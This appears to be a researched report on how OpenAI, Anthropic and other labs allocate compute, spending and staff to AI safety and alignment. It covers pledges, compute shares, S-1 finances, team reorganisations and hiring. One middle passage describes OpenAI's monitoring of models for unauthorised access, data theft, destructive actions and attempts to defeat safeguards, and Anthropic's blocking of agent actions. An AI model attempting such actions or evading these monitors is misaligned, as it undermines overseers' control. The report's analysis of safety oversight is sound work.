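Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023, about 103,000 H100-equivalents, is a rough stand-in for the compute it had "secured to date". Twenty percent of that is 20,600. If OpenAI had kept its promise in full by setting aside that much compute, but never added to it, the share would have been 5.3% of its capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.2% at the end of 2025.

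Other schedules give very different results. The table covers the three possibilities that Kahn's source described and the larger promise that many people took the pledge to be. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of what anyone received.

| Reading of the pledge | End of 2024: H100-equivalents (share of capacity) | End of 2025: H100-equivalents (share of capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 fleet in every year | 20,600 (5.3%) | 20,600 (1.2%) |
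| 5% of the 2023 fleet in every year | 5,150 (1.3%) | 5,150 (0.3%) |
| 1% of the 2023 fleet for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1,030 (0.3%) | 1,030 (0.06%) |
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 77,200 (20%) | 348,600 (20%) |

At the end of 2025, the bigger promise would have provided about 17 times as much compute as the most generous version of the actual one. Waiting also reduces the share of OpenAI's compute needed to keep the actual promise. In the third row, OpenAI would have to provide 17% of its 2023 fleet in the final year, about 17,500 H100-equivalents. That would have been a serious sacrifice in 2023, but it was only 1% of the company's capacity by the end of 2025.

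The starting figure could be too high or too low. It describes December 2023, five months after the announcement, and OpenAI's fleet was growing. If the July fleet was half as large, the fixed allotment falls to 10,300, or 0.6% of capacity at the end of 2025. Counting chips on order would raise the allotment. If OpenAI had already contracted by July 2023 for everything it would be using at the end of 2024, a generous assumption, the allotment would be 77,200, which is still only 4.4% of capacity at the end of 2025.

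Another way to judge the pledge is by what the compute could do. Epoch AI says a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. At that rate, 20,600 would be enough for roughly one such run at a time, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's best public model when it made the pledge. For a team of about 25, that is more than 800 H100-equivalents per person. A small team might have needed time to use that much well, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI if, as Kahn's sources said, it turned down requests while the team was far below its allotment.

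Experiments have also grown since then. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 chips. The full 20,600 H100s would be about a fifth of that number, and less in computing power if Astra's chips were faster. Researchers who need to retrain or test the newest models would get less done each year with a fixed number of chips.

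### What would have made it checkable

OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and decided on flex requests for more compute between budgets, so it already had much of the necessary information. It could have published how many chip-hours its researchers used for superintelligence alignment each quarter, along with the requests it had refused. That would have shown whether a low figure meant that researchers had little use for more compute or that managers wouldn't give it to them.

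A better pledge might have committed OpenAI to using at least 20,000 H100-equivalents in every quarter from October 2023 to June 2027 for research whose main purpose is to align systems smarter than people. Work on current products would not have counted. An outside auditor with access to the company's allocation records would have published the result. If OpenAI decided to use less compute, it would have had to announce the change and explain why beforehand.

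This version still shrinks as a share of OpenAI's compute, but anyone could have foreseen that in 2023. To keep up with growth, a pledge would have to be a share of current R&D compute, which would cost far more. Given the roughly even split between R&D and inference in 2025, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of that year, and a fifth of those is about 174,000. A company could reasonably refuse to promise that four years ahead and instead offer a smaller percentage or a fixed number of chips, as long as it said plainly which it meant.

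The definition of eligible work is the hardest part to write. People could disagree about whether work with several purposes meets a "main purpose" test. The auditor would need a list of projects and a rule for doubtful cases, and OpenAI would have to settle both before it knew which choices would help it reach the target.

### Since the pledge

No lab appears to have made a comparable numerical pledge since 2023. A 20% figure came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. The newsletter thezvi quotes Ethan Mollick, who said OpenAI was willing to "commit 20% of research inference compute", and an OpenAI employee, who joked, "superalignment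 achieved".

The new figure is an estimate of what a safeguard costs, and the company didn't promise to keep spending at that rate. Monitoring, like safeguard classifiers, is separate from alignment research.

Under Kwon's definition, OpenAI could easily meet the 2023 pledge. If the company monitored inference running on 103,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of its capacity at the end of 2025, the monitoring alone would take up 20,600 H100-equivalents. OpenAI could then say it was giving safety the full amount it had promised without adding any chips for alignment research.

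OpenAI's leaders have also described more recent increases. In August 2026 Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and to the new monitoring systems. The following month, while discussing Astra, Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment". Neither said how much compute this was or how the company had divided it.

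## What lab accounts show about compute and money

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. OpenAI had already published a 20% figure, but it was for the cost of monitoring its models, so the two can't be compared directly.

### Anthropic's week in July

The estimate is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The first covers how much AI research AI systems do themselves, the second how well people and monitoring software oversee AI agents, and the third how the company divides its compute. An outsider with access to the records can check compute use by counting chip-hours, and Anthropic chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026,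 *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or around $760 million a week. If research and development took 60% of that, as it did in 2025, then 6% of the R&D portion comes to about $27 million for the week, or $1.4 billion over a year. Both the spending estimate and the 60% share are uncertain, and spending in July was probably below the quarter's average. The sum is still very large by the standards of academic research, and it leaves well over $400 million a week for everything else that Anthropic calls AI R&D.

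Anthropic's safety total includes only work that serves safety alone. According to IT之家, it excludes mixed-purpose research, so those chip-hours fall in the other 94%. It also excludes the separate pool of compute that runs safeguard classifiers.

The 6% leaves out mixed-purpose work, which probably includes much of what Anthropic has called "alignment capabilities" research. More of the 6% would then be work that customers don't pay for, such as testing whether a model is hiding something or stress-testing it for dangerous abilities. This narrow count is more useful than a broad one for anyone worried that the market will fund only the profitable parts of alignment.

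News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI systems carry out. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all Anthropic's R&D compute used for research by AI systems, whether or not that research concerns safety.

IT之家's version is more likely to be right, since it is part of a much fuller account that also explains how Anthropic classified the work. The other version has some support, because EconoTimes notes that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would want to know how much the agents already use.

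As IT之家 reports the figures, safety took 12% of the compute in AI-driven research and 6% of the compute in all R&D. AI-driven research could then have used at most half of the total, because at half it would already account for all the safety compute. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research would have been 4%, lower than its share of AI-driven research. EconoTimes's reading of the figures supports no conclusion about safety. The 6% figure is better supported because both reports agree on it.

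### How conservative the estimate is

Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because of the two exclusions. Its argument about mixed-purpose work is sound, though limited. If a fifth of the compute outside the safety total went to work with a real safety benefit, counting half of that compute as safety would raise the share from 6% to more than 15%. Anthropic had an obvious incentive to count the work that way and didn't, which makes the figure more credible.

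Westover and Sheffield would also count doubtful work as capability research, because they want a rule that still works when companies relabel projects to escape limits. They consider restricting some harmless work a smaller mistake than letting real capability research through. By that standard, Anthropic's treatment of mixed-purpose work is right. A company that expected future limits to start from its current level might even prefer a high capability figure, although nothing suggests that this was Anthropic's reason.

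The argument about classifiers is weaker. Most of their compute is an operating cost of serving customers, not R&D, so leaving it out of a research share is correct, and it would be odd to call that generous.

Other choices raise the estimate. The denominator leaves out compute used to serve customers. If R&D took 60% of Anthropic's compute, safety research took 3.6% of the total. The numerator also covers more than alignment. If dangerous-capability tests and other misuse work made up half of the 6%, alignment research received 3% of R&D compute. The estimate is therefore conservative as a measure of all compute that benefits safety, but it could be too high for alignment research alone.

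A single week is also weak evidence about a whole year, because labs schedule large training runs in blocks, and one run starting or finishing can change every percentage. Anthropic's usual safety share is higher than 6% if the company was in the middle of a big run on 13 July, and lower if it was between runs. The week also came two months before Amodei promised to "redouble" the company's safety and alignment efforts, so the figure is only a baseline for judging that promise.

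A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean that a lab does little safety research. Anthropic's defence that safety research needs less compute plainly holds for a researcher who studies the inner workings of a finished model and doesn't have to train it again. The share also depends on how efficiently researchers use chips. If a team finds a way to run the same experiment on 100 chips instead of 1,000, safety's share of compute falls even though the researchers learn just as much, while a badly designed experiment that wastes chips raises it.

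But the same low figure would appear if managers kept turning down many good experiments that safety researchers wanted to run, which is what people close to OpenAI's Superalignment team described. Distinguishing these situations requires a record of refused requests as well as the share of compute. If a lab's safety researchers get all the compute they ask for and still use only 6%, the lab is short of people or ideas, and more chips wouldn't help much.

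Anthropic describes the measurements as prototypes and says that comparing labs would require a common method and independent verification. It plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor figures like these. It also expects the figures to change if developers agree on a pace for frontier development, which implies that the present split partly reflects competition.

### The other 94 percent

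Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised Anthropic for how it uses the rest of its compute. His complaints, listed in the newsletter issue *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include "massive" internal spending on compute to accelerate AI research, deals for $500 billion of compute, an in-house chip design team, and the finding that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Calvin's list doesn't mention the 6%, but his objection applies to it. If the other 94% speeds up AI research, there is less time to solve alignment, and safety work may fall behind even if its share of compute holds steady.

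Amodei answered that these four items were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That is a fair reply about long contracts and a chip team, which take years to set up and would be expensive to abandon. It is less convincing about internal compute, because a lab can reassign chips within days. A company that changed its mind in September could have changed its allocation that month too. A second measurement after the call would show whether it did.

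Amodei also proposed judging the company by what it has given up commercially. His examples include supporting California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He believes these outweigh Calvin's list. Mowshowitz agrees that they cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several cases.

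These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic will lose money for the sake of safety, and a compute share doesn't measure any of them. But nearly all of them concern misuse, regulation and geopolitics. Refusing a customer in China may be good policy, but it doesn't teach anyone how to align a model. Readers who think alignment is mostly solved and bad actors are the main danger should give Amodei's list a lot of weight, while those who think the technical problem is still open should care more about the research share and how quickly the rest of the research is moving.

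### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI described its August slowdown in a post on 18 August 2026. The company was responding to the Hugging Face breach in July and to its finding on 7 August that Astra, which had no part in the breach, might have critical cyber capabilities.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff attacked its research environments to find weaknesses and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared. Smaller runs continued so that researchers could test the safeguards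 and gather evidence of alignment before starting the largest.

Some coverage did not distinguish between these measures. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, called the halt "indefinite", which fits the largest run but not the two-week pause. She also quotes Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, as saying the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The disruption did not keep GPT-6 Astra from customers for long. By 8 September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun rolling it out a few days earlier.

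A pause like this is expensive, and OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused great cost and delay to frontier research. But this cost isn't spending on safety research. Suppose a lab has 100 units of R&D compute and uses 6 of them for safety. If it suspends capability runs that use 20 units and leaves those chips idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 6% to 7.5%, even though the safety teams have the same amount as before. Measuring a lab during a pause could therefore overstate its commitment to safety research.

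OpenAI's post describes one allocation decision. Many Astra workloads had to move to more secure environments before they could resume, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment workloads. For a few weeks, alignment researchers had first claim on a scarce resource that capability researchers also wanted. This is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than its statement that it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research", for which it gave no amount.

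Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down. Less than a month later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down.

### Twenty percent of what

The first layer of OpenAI's new monitoring is a set of activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When a detector flags a possible problem, it passes the case to automated investigators that use progressively more compute. These examine the model's tool use, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat the safeguards.

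OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools. Since 7 August, it has also required the monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools, for any purpose. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies a great deal between workloads. Reinforcement learning involves inference too, because a model has to produce many attempts at a task before the training can reward the better ones.

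If 1,000 chips are running Astra with tools, the monitors need about 200 more, or a sixth of the combined 1,200. In a cluster of 10,000 chips whose other work needs no monitoring, the monitors use 2% of the total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* first describes the 20% correctly, as overhead relative to the monitored workloads, but then refers to "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". The monitors could use that much only if OpenAI monitored nearly everything the cluster did and the overhead were somewhat higher than 20%.

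| Figure | What the compute was for | Out of which total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6% | Work serving safety alone, 13–20 July 2026 | AI R&D compute |
| Anthropic's 12%, as IT之家 reports it | Safety work, same week | Compute for AI-driven AI R&D |
| OpenAI's 20% | Monitoring models as they run, August 2026 | The inference compute being monitored |

Monitoring is an operating cost that grows with the amount of activity, so these numbers don't show that OpenAI devotes three times as large a share of its compute to safety as Anthropic. If OpenAI doubled its monitored reinforcement learning, the monitors would need twice as many chips. The company could then truthfully report that it had doubled its compute for safety, though the increase would have come from doing more capability research.

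Progress can also lower the overhead, which could look like a smaller commitment to safety. If OpenAI's researchers worked out how to catch the same behaviour with half the compute, the overhead would fall to 10%. A research share, by contrast, is supposed to fund such discoveries.

The monitoring still matters. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for it, so the company is absorbing the expense, and logs of what models try to do are valuable data for alignment researchers. Anthropic runs a similar system and has published figures on its activity, though IT之家's account gives no cost for it. In August 2026 the system reviewed more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of the most serious reach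 a human reviewer. Software does nearly all of this monitoring, so a lab can expand it greatly without hiring anyone.

The two companies also define alignment work differently. OpenAI's post lists, under alignment research, better reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and training that makes models more honest about their actions and limits. This work happens inside the main reinforcement learning runs and probably makes the models more useful too. Under Anthropic's rule, most of it would count as mixed-purpose and be left out of the safety figure. If OpenAI published a safety share using its own categories, that share could easily be several times Anthropic's even if researchers at both companies did the same work.

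### Anthropic's filing with investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration document that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over serious misstatements in an S-1, so its financial figures deserve more trust than those in a blog post or a leaked projection. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that neither the commission nor any other regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

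*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion since it began, still has $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. It recorded an accounting loss of about $80 billion because its stock rose in value, which forced it to revalue notes that would convert into shares. That loss does not measure what the company spent.

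Compute still makes up most of the running costs. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin was 11%, which implies costs of around $15 billion. Epoch AI estimates that compute cost nearly $10 billion, which would be about two thirds of that total, close to the 70% it estimated for 2025. This calculation is rough because it combines two sources and the adjusted margin excludes some expenses.

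Costs are also rising fast. R&D World, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic told investors in the spring to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of about $559 million, which implies costs of about $10.3 billion. If the projection was roughly right, spending grew by about 45% in a single quarter. A safety budget would have had to grow just as fast to keep its share, and it is hard to hire and train researchers at that pace.

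A filing of this kind shows a lab's total spending much better than it shows how the lab divides it. American accounting rules require a company to report what it spends on research and development, but they have no separate category for safety. The salaries of someone who looks for deception in models and someone who makes them better at coding go on the same line. Mowshowitz's ten main findings from the document include no safety budget. He does say that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, apparently to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

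That choice of emphasis is some evidence. In its essays for the public and prospective employees, Anthropic presents safety as the reason it exists. It had a motive to stress the opposite to investors, because safety spending beyond what customers want reduces investors' returns. According to Mowshowitz, the core business plan in the filing is to "close the loop", which means having AI improve AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails. That passage is probably better evidence than the company's mission statement of where its next billion dollars of research compute will go.

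The law would let Anthropic spend more on safety than its shareholders might like. As directors of a public benefit corporation, its board members must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally choose a majority of the board. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These arrangements let the people in charge put safety ahead of profit, but they don't set a minimum for alignment research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

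Cash does not limit Anthropic's safety budget. On the rough figures above, doubling the safety compute of July 2026 would cost around $1.4 billion a year, or about 1% of what the company had on hand. Chips are harder to find, and Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more of them than the $800 billion already covers. If Anthropic raised safety from 6% to 12% of R&D compute without adding chips, the rest of R&D would have about 6% less compute. How much that reduction matters depends on how close the race is. A company a few weeks ahead of its rivals might feel it could not accept the delay, while someone who thinks alignment is badly behind would consider the delay well worth it.

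The size of the commitments creates a further risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay its cloud providers whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, margins would come under heavy pressure, and research with no immediate commercial return would be a natural candidate for cuts. Slower demand could also help safety teams, who could use the idle chips at almost no extra cost because they would already be paid for. The contracts don't determine which would happen, but a company that had promised safety research a fixed minimum would have less room to cut it.

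### Grants to outside researchers

Labs also pay for alignment research by people they don't employ. In December 2023, OpenAI, in partnership with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in Superalignment grants for academics, nonprofits and individual researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI.

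These sums are tiny next to the companies' own spending. The Superalignment grants equalled 0.2% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project was 0.015% of the $50 billion that Brockman expected OpenAI to spend on compute in 2026.

Through its Fellows Program, Anthropic funds people who want to move into AI safety research and has its staff mentor them. For its 2026 rounds it offered each fellow $3,850 a week for four months, plus roughly $15,000 a month for compute, a total of about $125,000. A hundred fellows would cost $12.5 million, less than half the estimated price of the safety compute that Anthropic's own researchers used in that one week of July. Some of the fellows' work is the kind Anthropic would otherwise do itself, and the programme also helps it find people to hire.

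Comparing dollars understates what grants can do. A mathematician working on the theory of alignment needs a salary and little else, so $7.5 million pays for many years of work. Outside researchers can also publish findings that embarrass a lab, which employees may find harder. But they have less access to the newest models, and no realistic grant is large enough for experiments that need a frontier model. These grants widen the field at low cost, but they don't change how a lab divides its own resources enough to show in its accounts.

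In his reply to Calvin, Amodei mentions a recent contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. If that means 5% of Anthropic, it was worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of the November share sale, thousands of times the grants described above. "Public benefit" could cover medicine or poverty as easily as alignment, so the contribution can't be counted as safety research funding until the fund announces what it will pay for.

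### Labs inside larger companies

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta were publishing audited accounts long before Anthropic filed its S-1. But both report research and development for the whole business, so the cost of training a model is combined with that of phones, advertising systems or headsets. DeepMind's share of Google's computing fleet is also secret, so an outsider who learned how many chips its safety teams use still couldn't calculate what fraction of DeepMind's compute they receive.

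To allow comparison, a disclosure would have to divide all of a lab's compute by purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example for an invented lab. Capability research takes 66% of the lab's compute when nobody is pacing. Under a pacing agreement, that share falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Anthropic's figure for July would supply only one entry in such a breakdown.

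## Staff: team sizes, reorganisations and departures

No frontier lab appears to publish a regular count of its alignment researchers or to say what share of its research staff they make up. Outsiders rely on a few estimates by journalists and former employees, news of the teams that OpenAI has created and dissolved, and job advertisements. Staff numbers are steadier evidence than a compute figure for a single week, because a team usually grows or shrinks over months.

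### How many people work on safety

In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, gives a total of about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together employed more than 11,000. It puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three.

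If those are the figures Olson added up, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 between them, fewer than OpenAI alone. That would be surprising given Anthropic's stated mission, but differences in job titles could explain it as easily as differences in effort. A lab that gives the title "safety" to people who enforce its usage rules will appear to have more safety staff than one that counts them as operations staff. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed, so the figures can't show which lab does more. They suggest only that the four labs employed hundreds of safety staff in early 2026, not thousands.

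Soon after the column appeared, according to Mentat, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during the year. The company would have to hire almost 200 more safety staff to keep the same share of its workforce on safety.

The best-known count for OpenAI is older and much narrower. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left the company that April, said that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work, and AGI safety means techniques for preventing such systems from causing a catastrophe.

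*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives no staff list to support Kokotajlo's estimate and doesn't say how he decided who belonged to the group. He seems to have relied on what he knew of his colleagues from two years at the company, and he still had friends working on AGI safety there. The article names ten people who had left, including the Superalignment leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. If all ten belonged to the original 30, they account for ten of the 14 departures. The scale of the loss is therefore credible, but the exact numbers are uncertain. Some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, and it isn't clear whether Kokotajlo counted all of them, or any new recruits.

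OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial. It did not dispute the estimate or give its own. If the company had already replaced the people who left, it could easily have rebutted the criticism by publishing the number, though companies often have other reasons for keeping staffing private.

Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, but acknowledged he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned. People also disagree about how much the departures matter. Goldman cites prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who think AGI is decades away and the focus on its dangers is overhyped. On that view OpenAI lost little, but Goldman also points out that AGI safety researchers devised some of the most effective ways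 of controlling today's models, so their departure could weaken ordinary product safety too.

| Lab | Safety staff | Date | Who is included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30, falling to about 16 | 2024 | People working on AGI safety | Kokotajlo, in Goldman |
| OpenAI | About 200 | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, not defined | Mentat |
| xAI | 2 or 3 | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, not defined | Mentat |
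| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | About 170 together | March 2026 | Full-time safety staff, not defined | What remains of the total of 373 |
| Meta | No public figure found | – | – | – |

The first OpenAI row covers a small group concerned with future systems, while the second probably includes people who test current models and deal with misuse. The second figure is twelve times the first and dates from less than two years later. OpenAI may well have expanded its safety staff in that time, but these figures can't show by how much.

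### Why the ratios vary so much

The same problem affects the ratios of capability researchers to safety researchers that people quote in arguments about AI policy. Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees, including 1,000 researchers, of whom 50 work on alignment, 100 on other safety research and 850 on capability. Another 50 employees do safety work outside research, such as enforcing rules against misuse. The lab can count all 200 safety staff and say that it has about four capability researchers for each of them. A critic can count only the 50 alignment researchers and get a ratio of 17 to one, or compare everybody else in the company with those 50 and get 79 to one.

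Researchers who do mixed-purpose work widen the range further. Counting 50 of them under alignment instead of capability would cut the ratio from 17-to-one to eight-to-one.

Worldwide ratios of safety researchers to all AI researchers have worse problems. Estimates for 2025 put the number of AI safety researchers at around 1,250, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute and other people outside the labs. There is no good recent count of all AI researchers. One figure still in use comes from a report that the Chinese technology company Tencent published about nine years ago without explaining its method. A ratio based on that figure isn't worth repeating, because it divides a recent number by an old one that nobody can check.

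### OpenAI's teams after Superalignment

When Superalignment ended in May 2024, OpenAI still had a team called AGI Readiness, which worked on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, that team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 to early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes seven people who promoted OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI as saying the team worked to keep systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which is closer to alignment research. The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, but it was less than a third the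 size and did not clearly do the same research. OpenAI moved all seven to other jobs and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

In a larger change in July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. According to Gizmodo, Glaese also heads alignment, so one executive now oversees alignment, the rest of safety and a good deal of capability research.

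The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the claim but also quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, by then described as head of safety.

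The two accounts differ less than the headlines do, and both say that senior staff now handle separate risks. OpenAI had told a journalist in April 2025 that several teams shared its preparedness work, so the arrangement was partly in place a year earlier. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February 2026, moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI, and nobody appears to have lost a job. It is unclear whether anyone still assesses a model's overall risk. Jain might, but OpenAI hasn't explained how.

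### Resignations and dismissals

Several other senior people left OpenAI at about the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, along with Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. The sales chief and a former chief operating officer also left that summer. One of Axios' sources said of the departures overall that underperforming leaders were overdue to be cleared out. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and the safety departures may have been part of a general shake-up.

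Even a few departures, which hardly change a team's headcount, can leave the remaining staff with much less influence, as Sutskever's absence apparently did at Superalignment.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been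 working on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Both sides could be partly right, since a researcher can break an information rule while trying to make AI safer. OpenAI gave no details of the violations, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was a fair response. The three amount to less than 2% of a safety staff of about 200. They also fear that colleagues will now be less willing to disagree openly about safety, which headcounts wouldn't measure.

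Anthropic has had public resignations as well. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September drew far more attention, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Coxon left because of worries about safety, but his departure was a loss of capability staff rather than safety staff.

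People who leave a lab do not necessarily leave the field. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, and Scandinaro moved the other way in 2026. Such moves change which company has the expertise without changing how many people work in the field.

### What job advertisements show

Job advertisements are public and dated, so they are easier to check than anonymous accounts from inside a lab. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the open roles at leading labs in early March 2026 by type. Research accounted for 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% at Anthropic, up from 17% a year before, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%.

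OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings. Around 50 of these would have been in research of any kind and nearly 200 in sales. The study has no separate category for safety, so OpenAI could have had anywhere from none to a few dozen openings for alignment researchers.

These figures show that both companies wanted to add salespeople faster than researchers, but not that research was shrinking. A company whose openings triple in a year can advertise twice as many research jobs while their share falls by a third. Denain and Hutcheson also caution that a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. If ten safety researchers quit and a lab advertises for replacements, the advertisements look like expansion. A lab that hands more of its research to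 AI agents may advertise fewer research jobs without doing less research.

Estimates of safety hiring based on job advertisements depend on how alignment roles are classified. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* puts alignment and interpretability under research, and groups "AI safety" with security engineering and the staff who deal with abusive users. A reader who used the second category to measure safety hiring would miss most of the alignment researchers.

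80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*, apparently written in 2025, comes closer to measuring safety hiring. The career advice organisation runs a job board, for which it selects roles it considers relevant to safety. Over a year it saw fewer such roles at OpenAI and more at Google DeepMind. This fits the view that OpenAI's safety effort had weakened. However, the counts depend on the organisation's judgement of which roles are relevant, and labs may fill many senior posts without advertising them.

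By the summer of 2026 labs were looking to strengthen their safety teams, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). OpenAI was offering a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, which is safety research but not alignment. Even if OpenAI paid 200 people at the top of that range, their base pay would total $89 million a year, under 0.2% of the $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026. Stock awards would raise the cost a good deal, but salaries clearly don't prevent a lab of this size from doubling its safety staff. The obstacle might be a shortage of qualified people or a lack of interest.

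Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, listed on its *Leading AI companies* page. Someone could use it to follow alignment roles by name, see how long each stayed open and check which team the new hire would join.

### Separate teams or embedded ones

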